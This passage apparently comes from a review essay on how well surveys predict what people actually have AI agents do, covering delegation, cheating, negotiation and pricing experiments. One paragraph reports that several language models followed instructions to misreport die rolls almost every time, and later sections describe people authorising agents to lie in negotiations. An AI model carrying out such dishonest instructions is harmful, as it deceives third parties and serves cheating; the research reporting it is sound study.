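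Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, started with behaviour instead, using recordings of people working with coding agents to build simulated users that could respond to a different agent. The simulation recorded what each person wanted, what they accepted or rejected, and what had prompted each request. It couldn't just resend the old messages, because a complaint about one agent's mistake makes no sense if the new agent doesn't make it.

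Sixteen people then read replays of their own sessions with three other agents. They thought 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them and another 38% partly did, but they rejected the other 13%. Five people found their simulated selves too formal or wordy, and three said the simulation kept insisting on something they would have dropped. In a separate test on 89 recorded sessions, about half of the replays included a simulated request for work the real person had never requested.

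These simulations have an important advantage over role play, because they come from people doing their own work for their own reasons. However, Kim and colleagues had to assume that people accepted anything they didn't object to, though some may not have noticed it or bothered to complain. The verdicts are also partly hypothetical, because participants were judging what they would have said to an agent they hadn't used, in a session that had already ended.

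## What do people have AI agents do when money or other people are at stake?

In some experiments, unlike in Yan's simulated day, the delegate's choices changed how much real money participants earned or which charity received a donation. The sums were usually small, and many of the "AI agents" were much simpler than the ones companies now sell.

*A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) sorts experiments by how real the AI is. In a conceptual experiment, "AI" is only a word in the text, as in most vignette studies. In a stylised experiment, researchers build a program just for the study. Other experiments use a system made for another purpose, such as ChatGPT, either under controlled conditions or where people normally use it. An experiment can therefore have real stakes or a realistic agent without having both. For example, when students had OpenClaw send an email to a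 test account, the agent was realistic but the stakes were not real.

### The same decision with and without a real donation

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) compared real and hypothetical stakes using a donation choice modelled on the trolley problem. By default, a $5 donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, but participants could switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. Participants read that both charities were highly effective, and the choice didn't affect their own pay.

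Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant, whose own decision would then count for both. People who delegated never learned which charity got the money. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of people who had decided for themselves, but participants knew only that it was "an artificial intelligence".

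In the first study, all 800 participants, mostly students at a German technical university, faced real stakes. When the delegate was an AI, 17% delegated, compared with 6.75% when it was a person. Delegation rates did not differ significantly between choosing which charity would receive a donation and choosing which donation voucher to destroy.

The second study had 894 participants in Germany and 3,949 in the United States, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a hypothetical version.

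| | Delegated to a person | Delegated to an AI | Extra delegation to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | 15.9% | 29.7% | 14 points |
| Hypothetical stakes | 20.7% | 25.9% | 5 points |
| Hypothetical minus real | 5 points | −4 points | −9 points |

Overall, 22.8% of people delegated with real stakes and 23.3% with hypothetical ones, so there was almost no average bias. In both versions, people delegated more to an AI than to a person, but the difference was about 60% smaller with hypothetical stakes. That is an effect bias of about −9 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −13 to −4. These results closely resemble the invented survey with flat answers.

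In Hüholt and Szech's study, the share of people delegating to the AI was about 13% lower when the decision was hypothetical (25.9%, down from 29.7%). They describe delegation as 40% less likely, which overstates the change because the figure comes from dividing one odds ratio by another.

The two versions differed in more than their stakes. In the real version, people who kept the decision had 20 seconds to pick a charity on the next screen, and the donation would go out in their name. In the hypothetical version, people only ticked whether they would decide or delegate, knowing they would never have to pick a charity. Delegating therefore spared people an awkward choice only in the real version.

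These differences could have raised or lowered delegation overall, but they can't so easily explain why real stakes increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to a person, since both groups saw the same changes in format. In an ordinary delegation survey, people also say whether they would make a decision without actually making it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a survey can get an effect wrong, but it can't show how much of the error arises because there is no real donation and how much because people don't make a real choice.

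### Did people trust the AI or want an excuse?

Hüholt and Szech think that people wanted to avoid responsibility and that delegating to an AI gave them a better excuse than delegating to a stranger. Participants in the first study knew almost nothing about either delegate, but 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision. Only one of the 27 people who delegated to another participant gave that reason, though 44% of them said they wanted to hand over responsibility.

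In the second study, participants also rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.81 with real stakes and 2.63 with hypothetical ones among those who could delegate to the AI, and 2.47 in both versions among those who could delegate only to a person. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people raised their opinion of the AI to justify using it.

The difference is small, and self-deception is only one possible explanation. Another is that people who learn a university will let an AI direct a real donation reasonably infer that the AI is competent. The ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they do show that trust can depend on whether someone has a real decision to hand over.

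Wheeler and colleagues found that people who trusted an agent more wanted to delegate more, but their survey measured both at the same time. If people sometimes trust an agent because they want to delegate to it, making agents more trustworthy will increase delegation by less than the survey implies.

### Do people object to machines making moral decisions?

In hypothetical studies, people often say that machines shouldn't make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018), cited by Hüholt and Szech, found this objection in scenarios about driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the machine's decision turned out well. Hypothetical studies alone can't show whether people who reject moral machines in surveys would use them when the decision is real.

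In the donation experiment, people delegated more to the AI than to a person even when the stakes were hypothetical, which doesn't support that conclusion. Real stakes only strengthened that preference, so something else must explain much of the conflict with the earlier research. The human delegate was a random participant with no special expertise, whereas a medical scenario brings a doctor to mind. Participants were also deciding whether to hand over their own choice, rather than judging whether machines should make such choices in general. And by the time of the second study, many people had used ChatGPT, which didn't exist in 2018.

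The same problem affects any comparison between a hypothetical study and a separate study with real stakes. If the tasks, participants and dates differ too, any of them could have caused the different results.

The two findings may not conflict, because someone can prefer an AI to a stranger and still think neither should decide. About 70% of people who could delegate a real donation to the AI kept the decision for themselves.

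Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, found this pattern outside moral dilemmas. In two laboratory experiments with financial incentives, one about hiring and one about forecasting, they measured how willing each participant was to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a person. Participants delegated to both less often than was best for them, even when they knew the delegates performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that some apparent distrust of algorithms is a wish to make one's own decisions.

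A survey that asks only about an AI can't separate reluctance to delegate to an AI from reluctance to delegate at all. If 60% of respondents refuse to let an AI agent choose their flight, a developer might try to make the agent more accurate, but that won't help much if the same people would also refuse a human travel agent. Wheeler and colleagues did ask about human workers, and respondents trusted them more than AI agents, whereas people in these experiments delegated more to AI agents than to humans. But Wheeler and colleagues measured trust in everyday tasks and gave respondents no real decision to delegate, so the difference could have several causes.

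People are sometimes willing to give up control. In *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer had people choose between lotteries. From the start, most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payout. Noticeably fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to match their preferences based on their earlier choices, and dissatisfaction with its picks wasn't the main reason. This is awkward for developers of personalised agents, who might expect people to prefer an agent that imitates them.

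Delegating can also change how other people behave. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) used a game in which one person lends money and another decides whether to repay. Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person. But borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm, because they thought the lender had made less effort. Lenders answering a survey would have to foresee this reaction to know whether they want an agent, and many probably wouldn't foresee it.

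### Using an agent without preferring it

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used a commercial language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions they wrote for a bargaining game. The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They received $10 plus a bonus, averaging $4.50, that depended on how much their trades earned them.

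Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had already planned. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

| | Used it for at least one offer | Would choose it for a future game |
|---|---|---|
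| Advisor | 72% | 44% |
| Coach | 62% | 15% |
| Delegate | 65% | 19% |

The remaining 21% said they would choose no AI. About 157 people let the Delegate make an offer, but only 47 named it as their favourite, so at least 110 used it even though they preferred something else. A developer planning to sell only a Delegate would badly underestimate its use by asking people to pick their favourite kind of help.

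The two columns measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The survey offered four options, while a player in the Delegate game could choose only between the Delegate and no help. Players also counted as using the Delegate even if they used it just once. In Delegate games, players still proposed 54% of the accepted trades that the researchers could classify.

Speed may also have affected use. Gemini took about 11 seconds to respond, and players had 60 seconds for each proposal. Players using the Advisor had to read its suggestion and decide what to do in the remaining time, while the Delegate made the move for them. Written scenarios rarely mention such delays, though a delay could easily determine whether someone reviews an agent's work.

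Zhu and colleagues argue that people preferred the Advisor even though the Delegate earned groups more. The evidence that the Delegate earned groups more is weak. In an earlier study, groups with the Delegate earned more than groups without AI, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

### Cheating without having to ask for it

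Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied a wish that people may not want to state, which is to earn more money by lying. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Those with a machine gave it instructions in one of three ways.

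| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

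In a second experiment with 801 people, participants in the machine groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first experiment.

The machines were simple programs the researchers wrote for the study. To cheat using rules, participants had to specify, for example, that the machine should report a one as a six. With the dial, they could ask for profit without specifying any false reports, and the program changed the numbers until they reached the total for that dial setting. Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, and that vague instructions make this easier.

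The 15% figure depends partly on how Köbis and colleagues defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main results held when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, and changing the dial's labels made little difference. The evidence that vaguer interfaces increase cheating is therefore strong, though the exact size of the drop in honesty is less certain.

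Lying could earn real money, but at most 25 cents. People may behave differently when more money is involved, as the dictator games with £1 and £5 showed.

Any survey that asks people outright what they want an agent to do has a serious problem, because it could accurately measure what they endorse without predicting what they will have the agent do. Suppose an airline loses Maya's suitcase, and she has an agent claim compensation. If a survey asked, "Should the agent exaggerate what was in the suitcase?", she would probably say no, because saying yes would mean approving a lie. In real use, she might just type "get me as much as you can" and not ask how the agent did it.

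A researcher who wants to predict people's instructions should have respondents give them in the form the product uses, then check what an agent does with them. This still wouldn't show what people want on reflection. Someone who set the dial to profit might be pleased with the extra 25 cents, or ashamed after seeing a list of false reports.

In a third experiment, Köbis and colleagues tested typed instructions, which most current agents take. They had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and an AI chatbot. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. The instructions for the human and the chatbot did not clearly differ.

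People who read the instructions without knowing which kind of agent they were for judged 40% of them dishonest. Some of the extra cases may be misunderstandings, but a researcher who relied on writers' accounts of what they meant could miss much veiled dishonesty. For agents that take typed instructions, 25% to 40% is a better guide than the 85% who cheated with the dial.

AI agents were more likely than human agents to cheat when told to. When the written instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents complied less than half the time, although refusing cost them money. Newer models may refuse more often, but if an agent does whatever it is told, a wish to cheat that a survey failed to detect will lead directly to a false claim.

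Köbis and colleagues found a similar pattern with a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had an agent declare their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and most people wanted either kind of agent to be honest.

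After trying the die-roll task themselves and writing instructions for both kinds of agent, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. In the second experiment, about half of those who had a choice delegated the task. The difference may not reflect a gap between what people say and what they do, because the stakes were again only one of several differences between the groups. The two groups also used different interfaces, and only the first group had already tried both ways of doing the task.

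### Fairer in advance than in the moment

Although instructing an agent can make people behave worse, *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) found that people were fairer when they programmed an agent than when they acted directly.

Two of the tasks involved dividing 20 lottery tickets, which gave participants a chance to win $30. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. In the impunity game, only the player who rejects the split gets nothing. In a separate negotiation, participants sold mobile phones to a buyer who made consistently poor offers, and the points they earned became lottery tickets.

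| | Programmed an agent | Acted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of 20 tickets (197 people) | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Accepted an offer of two or three tickets (198 people) | 39% | 62% |
| Accepted such an offer in a repeat experiment (300 people) | 45% | 60% |
| Reached a deal with the tough buyer (96 people) | 23% | 44% |

"Fairer" here means closer to an equal split, and refusing a bad offer also counts as fairer. In the ultimatum game and the negotiation, refusing could leave participants with nothing, so sticking to a fair rule was often expensive.

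The agents had almost no autonomy. In the ticket games, they carried out choices that participants had already made. The other players were scripts, though participants believed they were playing with real people or agents acting for real people. Participants had a real chance of winning money, but their choices did not actually harm or benefit anyone else.

The repeat experiment also included a third group, who used no agent but decided in advance whether they would accept each possible offer, from 0 to 20 tickets. They accepted unfair offers 46% of the time, almost the same rate as people who programmed an agent. This suggests that planning ahead made people stricter, with or without an agent. Someone who considers every possible offer may look for a consistent rule, such as refusing anything below six tickets, while someone who has just been offered three tickets has to decide whether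 three are better than none.

Delegation scenarios also ask people to decide in advance, so they may predict the rules people give an agent better than they predict which offers people accept when they see them. Maya might tell her agent to refuse any refund below half the fare, then accept 30% herself when the airline offers it. Her survey answer would match the agent's instructions but not her own behaviour. This example doesn't show whether she would change those instructions after a tough negotiation.

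Programming an agent doesn't make people more generous in every situation. The German research centre RC Trust (2026) reported first results from a study by Terrucha and Köbis designed for 3,200 participants. Participants played four games, sometimes directly and sometimes through agents that ranged from simple rules to language models. They controlled the agents' rules, goals, training data or prompts.

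In the dictator game, participants made more generous choices through an agent, but delegation reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In these three games, the result of cooperating depends on what the other player does. Delegation may reduce cooperation because people who plan ahead protect themselves against a partner who might not cooperate. They don't need this protection in the dictator game because the other player makes no choice.

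That can't be a general rule. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and Suchon, in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Cooperation increased when participants delegated, even though they wrongly expected artificial agents to contribute less than people. The researchers suggest that an agent can keep people to a cooperative plan they might otherwise abandon after feeling betrayed.

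In the study by Terrucha and Köbis, people were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. A survey of people who had never delegated would miss this and might record a general reluctance that disappears after two profitable rounds.

Even the dictator game has produced conflicting results. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with another person and let them involve ChatGPT, although doing so took much longer. About 35% involved it, and they gave significantly less than the others. Since they chose to use the AI, they may have already differed from the rest. But people who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve it, which should have made this group more generous.

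The AI's job also differed, since ChatGPT carried out the transfer by telling the recipient about a payment code, whereas participants in Terrucha and Köbis's study instructed an agent that then played for them. Writing a rule for how to treat someone may remind people to be fair, while having an AI hand over a small payment may make it easier to be selfish. A survey question about whether "an AI agent" should share money fairly wouldn't distinguish between these two jobs.

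## Do instructions given in advance match what people later choose?

When Maya tells an agent to book "the cheapest flight", she is responding before the situation arises, as she would in a survey. The stakes are real because the agent will act on her instruction, but the instruction can still fail to capture what she wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never thought to rule out.

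Suppose 70% of survey respondents say an agent should always take the cheapest flight, and 70% of real users tell their agents to do so. If half of those users would have paid $40 more to avoid the layover they got, the survey matched the instructions, but neither reflected which flight those users wanted.

### Telling an agent or showing it

Ellis and Huang compared people's written instructions with their choices. Their main analysis covered 267 adults in the United States. Participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, such as $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40 (an invented example). They then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose lotteries for them, and finally made 13 new choices between similar lotteries.

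Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices twice, once from their 13 earlier choices and once from the written prompt. Before making the new choices, participants decided whether an AI acting for them should use the earlier choices or the prompt.

The payment rule gave people a reason to take every step seriously. The researchers randomly drew one of four sets of answers to the new problems: the AI's answers based on the person's choices, its answers based on the prompt, its answers based on whichever source the person had picked, or the person's own answers. They then drew one problem from that set and paid out the lottery chosen in it, so a careless choice or a vague prompt could cost the person money. Participants didn't know that the researchers would compare their new choices with the AI's predictions, so they had no reason to stick to their prompts just to be consistent.

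| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Claude predicted significantly better from the choices than from the prompt, but the gap was only about three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13. Neither source improved much on the 65% that Claude got right knowing nothing about the person. Some of the remaining errors were probably unavoidable, since someone who finds two lotteries about equally attractive could pick either. A standard economic formula fitted to the same 13 choices was about as accurate as Claude, at 75%.

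Two earlier choices worked as well as the prompt, as long as they came from the harder problems. With two easy choices, where one lottery was clearly better, Claude reached only 68%. Almost everyone answers an easy question the same way, so the answer reveals little about any one person. To learn how Maya feels about layovers, an agent should likewise ask her about two flights she would find hard to choose between.

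Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mostly to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. To test this, they gave Claude each person's choices and the same writing instructions, and had it write the prompt instead. Claude's prompts predicted the new choices significantly better than people's own prompts did, and about as well as the choices themselves. They were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for people's own.

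This shows that a written prompt can hold as much useful information as 13 choices. It is weaker evidence about why people's own prompts fell short. Participants could also see their earlier choices while writing, but some may not have studied them, and others may have described how they thought they should choose. The result also depended on which AI wrote the prompts. Those from GPT-5.4 were right 71% of the time, no better than the ones people wrote.

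### Who gained most from showing

Choices predicted better than prompts for 46% of participants, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest. The advantage of choices was largest among people whose decisions departed most from standard economic theory.

Many people who prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40 switch when both chances are divided by four. They then choose a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. Standard theory predicts no switch, because both chances shrank by the same proportion. Economists call such reversals Allais-type patterns, after Maurice Allais.

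Ellis and Huang looked for four such reversals in each person's first 13 choices. Among people with none, prompts and choices were about equally accurate. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for prompts and 2.6 points for choices, so the advantage of choices was about six points larger among people with all four than among people with none. One possible reason is that a rule of always taking the highest average payout fits in a sentence, while being cautious only when a guaranteed option is available takes more explaining.

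People could not clearly tell whether their prompt or their choices would work better for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate source, which is not significantly better than chance. The problem was mainly their expectations, since 82% picked the source they expected to do at least as well as the other. On average, people who picked their prompt wrongly expected it to do better than their choices. People who picked their choices were right on average that these would do better, but they greatly overestimated the difference.

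The 56% figure is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems. The two sets of predictions differed on only roughly three out of 13 problems, so luck must often have decided which source was more accurate. Even people who knew their own tastes perfectly would sometimes have picked the less accurate one. The evidence that people expected too large a difference is more convincing.

In this experiment, when the prompt conflicted with the history of choices, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. The accuracy figures imply that Claude's predictions from the earlier choices were right in about 57% of its conflicts, so always following the prompt would have been wrong in most of them.

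That doesn't mean agents should generally trust people's habits over their words. Maya might write "no flights before 7 a.m." because she has booked several cheap early flights and regretted them all. An agent that learned from her bookings would book another. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's statements and choices differ for reasons like this, it may be unclear which show their true preferences.

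Their experiment also covered only lotteries, and the new problems closely resembled the old ones, which is the best case for learning from past choices. An agent could not learn from any number of flight bookings whether it may send Maya's passport scan to a hotel, but she could tell it in one sentence. Learning from examples may still help with some permissions. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) found in *Preference Is Not Permission* that people's own example judgments were better than preset instructions for predicting when they would allow an automatic purchase, though the 15 participants were role-playing and bought nothing.

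### Deciding before the other person moves

Even a perfectly worded instruction might not match what someone would choose in the moment. Experimental economists have studied this with the strategy method, in which people state in advance how they would respond to every move another player could make. The researcher then carries out the response to the move the other player actually makes. In the ultimatum game, for example, a participant who hasn't seen the offer might commit to accepting at least $3 out of $10. In the direct-response method, the participant sees the offer before deciding. Both methods use real money, so hypothetical bias can't explain a difference between them.

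The strategy method is popular because it produces far more data than direct responses do. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game in which the first player could either end the game or let the second player choose. Only five of 66 first players let the second player choose, so direct responses would have produced five second-player decisions instead of 66.

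Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, nine had mixed results and four found a clear difference. These results are encouraging for advance instructions, but a simple count doesn't account for studies that found no difference because they were too small to detect one.

Some of the studies let people revise their advance answers once they knew the situation, and most people kept them. Two of 63 people changed their decision about insuring their earnings after learning how much they had to insure. In an ultimatum game with many rounds, people revised their minimum acceptable offer 5.9% of the time, most often when the actual offer was just below it. In a trust game, 12 of 80 people changed how much they returned to the other player, half returning more and half returning less. These figures may understate how often people would have decided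 differently without an earlier answer, because people may dislike changing their minds.

People departed more often from the strategy they had submitted when someone else had recommended one. In a game about cooperation between generations, three of 31 choices differed from the player's submitted strategy, compared with eight of 30 when the researchers recommended a strict strategy that punished any failure to cooperate. Typically, a player had adopted the recommended strategy but then cooperated when it called for punishment. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to be careful with default settings, because someone who accepts a company's suggested rule for an agent may not want the agent to apply it in every case.

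### Anger and advance decisions

The largest differences in the survey by Brandts and Charness were in punishment, such as rejecting an unfair offer at one's own expense. All five studies that measured it found less punishment when people decided in advance. The table shows results from four of them.

| What people could punish | Punished when deciding in advance | Punished when deciding afterwards |
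|---|---|---|
| An unfavourable move after a misleading message | 28% | 56% |
| An unfavourable move after an honest message | 12% | 27% |
| A selfish move, when punishing it was cheap | 0% | 42% |
| An unequal offer in a simplified ultimatum game | 30% | 44% |
| An offer of 3 out of 10 in an ultimatum game | About 50% | Almost 90% |

The first two rows come from the same experiment, in which a misleading message roughly doubled the punishment rate under both methods. Advance answers therefore correctly showed that deception matters, but they understated the increase, which was 16 percentage points in advance and 29 afterwards. Brandts and Charness knew of no case in which an effect appeared with the strategy method but not with direct responses, though they describe one case of the reverse. If that pattern holds, advance answers may miss or understate an effect, but they will rarely show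 one that is absent from direct responses.

Later research makes the punishment result less certain. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports an online experiment with more than 8,000 participants, in which deciding in advance did not appear to change how often people rejected unfair offers. Deciding in advance made them less likely to reject fair offers, which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes. In de Melo and colleagues' work, people who planned ahead rejected more unfair offers than those who decided on the spot, the opposite of the earlier pattern.

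The large experiment deserves the most weight, but it used very simple games with two options. We don't yet know whether people's instructions for dealing with unfair treatment are generally too harsh or too lenient by their own later standards.

Theory doesn't guarantee that the two methods will agree either. Chen and Schonger (2023) explain in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* that the methods are equivalent if only the money counts, but participants act on how much they value each outcome, so the strategy method may give badly biased results. The way researchers ask may also affect what people think is appropriate. In *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, people saw fairness as the stronger social norm when they made decisions without knowing the other player's move, but saw reciprocity, or responding in kind, as the stronger one when they gave an answer for each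 possible move. A settings page that lists everything an airline might do could similarly encourage Maya to think about responding in kind, even if she would just want a fair refund when the time came.

### One negotiation, different instructions

People's instructions may also change once they have some experience. Mell, Lucas and colleagues studied this in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020) by asking people how far an agent could go when negotiating for them. Participants rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The researchers combined ten of these ratings into a deception score, which covered lying, withholding information and using negative emotions such as anger to manipulate the other side.

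In their first study, 741 people imagined negotiating for something important, such as a car or a house. Those who imagined programming an agent approved of deception slightly more than those who imagined negotiating themselves, with average scores of 4.17 and 3.86. A second study with 173 people found a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant. These results are somewhat at odds with de Melo and colleagues' finding that people are fairer through an agent, but the two teams measured different things, and someone can want a fair split while still letting an agent bluff to get it.

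People with more negotiating experience approved of deception more, though the link was weak in the first study (a correlation of 0.16) and moderate in the second (0.31). These correlations can't show that experience changed anyone's mind, since people comfortable with bluffing may negotiate more.

The third study therefore measured people's choices before and after a negotiation. The analysis included 190 people, who first chose settings for an agent they believed would negotiate against other participants. They then spent up to ten minutes dividing 20 items with what they thought was another participant's agent, with a chance to win money that depended on their score. Finally, they chose their own agent's settings again.

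The researchers randomly assigned each person a tough or a fair opponent. The tough one started by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly, while the fair one made balanced offers. Half of each type were polite and half were rude, but politeness made no reliable difference to the settings.

| Opponent | Deception score before | Deception score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough (110 people) | 4.10 | 4.32 | +0.22 (p = 0.16) |
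| Fair (80 people) | 4.30 | 3.99 | −0.31 (p = 0.03) |

The two changes differed significantly, by 0.53 points on the seven-point scale (p = 0.02), or about 0.4 of a standard deviation. This is a modest effect, but notable for a single short negotiation. The clearer change in the overall score was the fall after a fair negotiation, although Mell and colleagues emphasise that tough opponents made people more willing to deceive.

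The evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.02 suggests. The group that met tough opponents happened to start with lower scores, which explains part of the difference in how much the groups' scores changed. After the negotiation, the groups' scores differed by only 0.33 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.8. The researchers had also aimed for groups of equal size but ended up with unequal ones, so differences in who dropped out may have affected the result.

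### Better informed or merely provoked?

People's second settings are probably a better guide to what they want if they learned something useful from the negotiation, but the first settings may be better if they were just annoyed. *Welcome to the Real World*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Mell, Lucas and Gratch, gives the results for each tactic, which help to distinguish these explanations.

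People may have been better informed. Tough opponents earned an average of 36.6 points and fair ones 32.0, so participants who faced tough opponents saw that hard bargaining can earn more points. Those who faced fair opponents saw that they could reach a reasonable deal without tricks.

After meeting a tough opponent, people's approval of lying rose from 3.63 to 4.09, and their approval of using negative emotion to manipulate rose from 3.59 to 3.99. The encounter had no detectable effect on their approval of tough bargaining, such as making an extreme opening demand, even though they had seen it work. None of the opponents lied or hid information, so participants had no new evidence that lying was common or effective, and the changes look more like retaliation than learning.

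Rude opponents had no more effect than polite ones, and the result remained when the researchers accounted for how many points people had earned, so it wasn't simply a reaction to rudeness or losing. Mell and colleagues suggest a "tit-for-tat" response, in which people answer tough tactics with tough tactics. Yet the new settings would apply to a different opponent, who had done nothing to them. For example, an airline might treat Maya badly, and she might then tell her agent to lie to a hotel that had no part in it.

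Alternatively, people may have reasonably concluded that other participants would be tough too, and wanted protection, though they had only one negotiation to go on. Asking for the settings again a week later would help distinguish these explanations. Settings that drifted back towards their original level would suggest passing annoyance, while lasting changes would be more consistent with learning. Because the study measured the second settings immediately, it shows that experience can change people's instructions, but not that the later instructions are closer to what people would prefer on reflection.

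### When people stop delegating

Experience can also change whether people use an agent at all. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people in Germany act as firms setting prices for the same product. They played in pairs, and the firm with the lower price made all the sales. Each person played five games of many rounds, usually against a new rival each time, and one game counted towards their pay.

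A third of the participants set every price themselves. Another third could hand all their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game. The rest could adopt the same algorithm but override its suggestions. The algorithm charged the price that earned the two firms the most together, as long as the rival did the same. If the rival undercut that price, the algorithm switched to a low price until both firms had charged it, then returned to the high price.

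Between 45% and 86% of people adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. Adoption was about 29 percentage points higher among people who could override it. It fell significantly over time in both groups, by about 2 points per game among people who could override the algorithm and by about 5 points per game among people who had to hand over full control, a total of about 20 points for the latter group between the first game and the last.

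These people had already practised against the algorithm for 15 rounds and seen figures on how it performed in an earlier experiment, so they knew far more about it than most survey respondents know about an agent. Even so, their first decisions were poor predictors of their fifth.

The decline seems to come mainly from pairings in which only one firm gave the algorithm full control. In 44 of 127 such pairings, the other player repeated a cycle of undercutting the algorithm and then matching its low price to restore cooperation. Adopters who faced this strategy earned an average of 21 points per round, compared with 90 for those who didn't. The players who used it would themselves have earned more by cooperating. Normann and colleagues think these players cared about beating their rival.

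Average earnings per round among people who could hand over full control suggest that giving up on the algorithm after a game like that is a mistake, even though it seems sensible.

| | Rival used the algorithm | Rival set prices personally |
|---|---|---|
| Used the algorithm | 120 | 57 |
| Set prices personally | 95 | 50 |

People who used the algorithm earned more on average, whatever their rival did. Adopters and non-adopters may have differed in other ways, so the table can't show that any particular person should have kept using it. But many people seem to have stopped using a useful tool after an unlucky pairing. Their later choices, though based on more experience, may have been worse for them than their first ones.

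Measuring adoption only in the first game would have overestimated later demand, while measuring it only in the last game would have missed how willing people were to try the algorithm. The direction of the change may depend on the agent, since people whose agents rarely cause trouble may approve more actions automatically over time. Most people who could override the algorithm kept adopting it but often rejected its prices, which even repeated measurements of adoption would have missed. They followed its suggestions to set the high price only 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game. Many apparently wanted the algorithm's advice but did not want it to decide.

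## Do approvals and settings in deployed agents show what people want?

A survey predicting that people would keep using the pricing algorithm would have been wrong about their behaviour but perhaps right about what served them best. Records from working agents raise the same problem on a much larger scale. They show what people approve when their own files are at risk, but someone may click "approve" because they want the action, haven't read the request or want to dismiss the prompt.

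### When choices are poor evidence

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the preferences people reveal through their choices from what it calls normative preferences, which represent their true interests. Economists usually assume that choices reveal these interests. Normative preferences are close to considered preferences, though people can reflect carefully and still misjudge their own interests. The paper describes five conditions that make choices more likely to differ from interests, with evidence mostly from savings and investment.

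One is passive choice, in which people keep whatever option someone else has set for them. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled people automatically but let them leave, 86% to 96% were in the plan. The same thing can happen with Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic. It used to ask users to approve most actions unless they changed the setting. In August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default, and according to its *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions start that way in the most common settings for interactive work. A rise in automated review since August is therefore weak evidence that more users want it.

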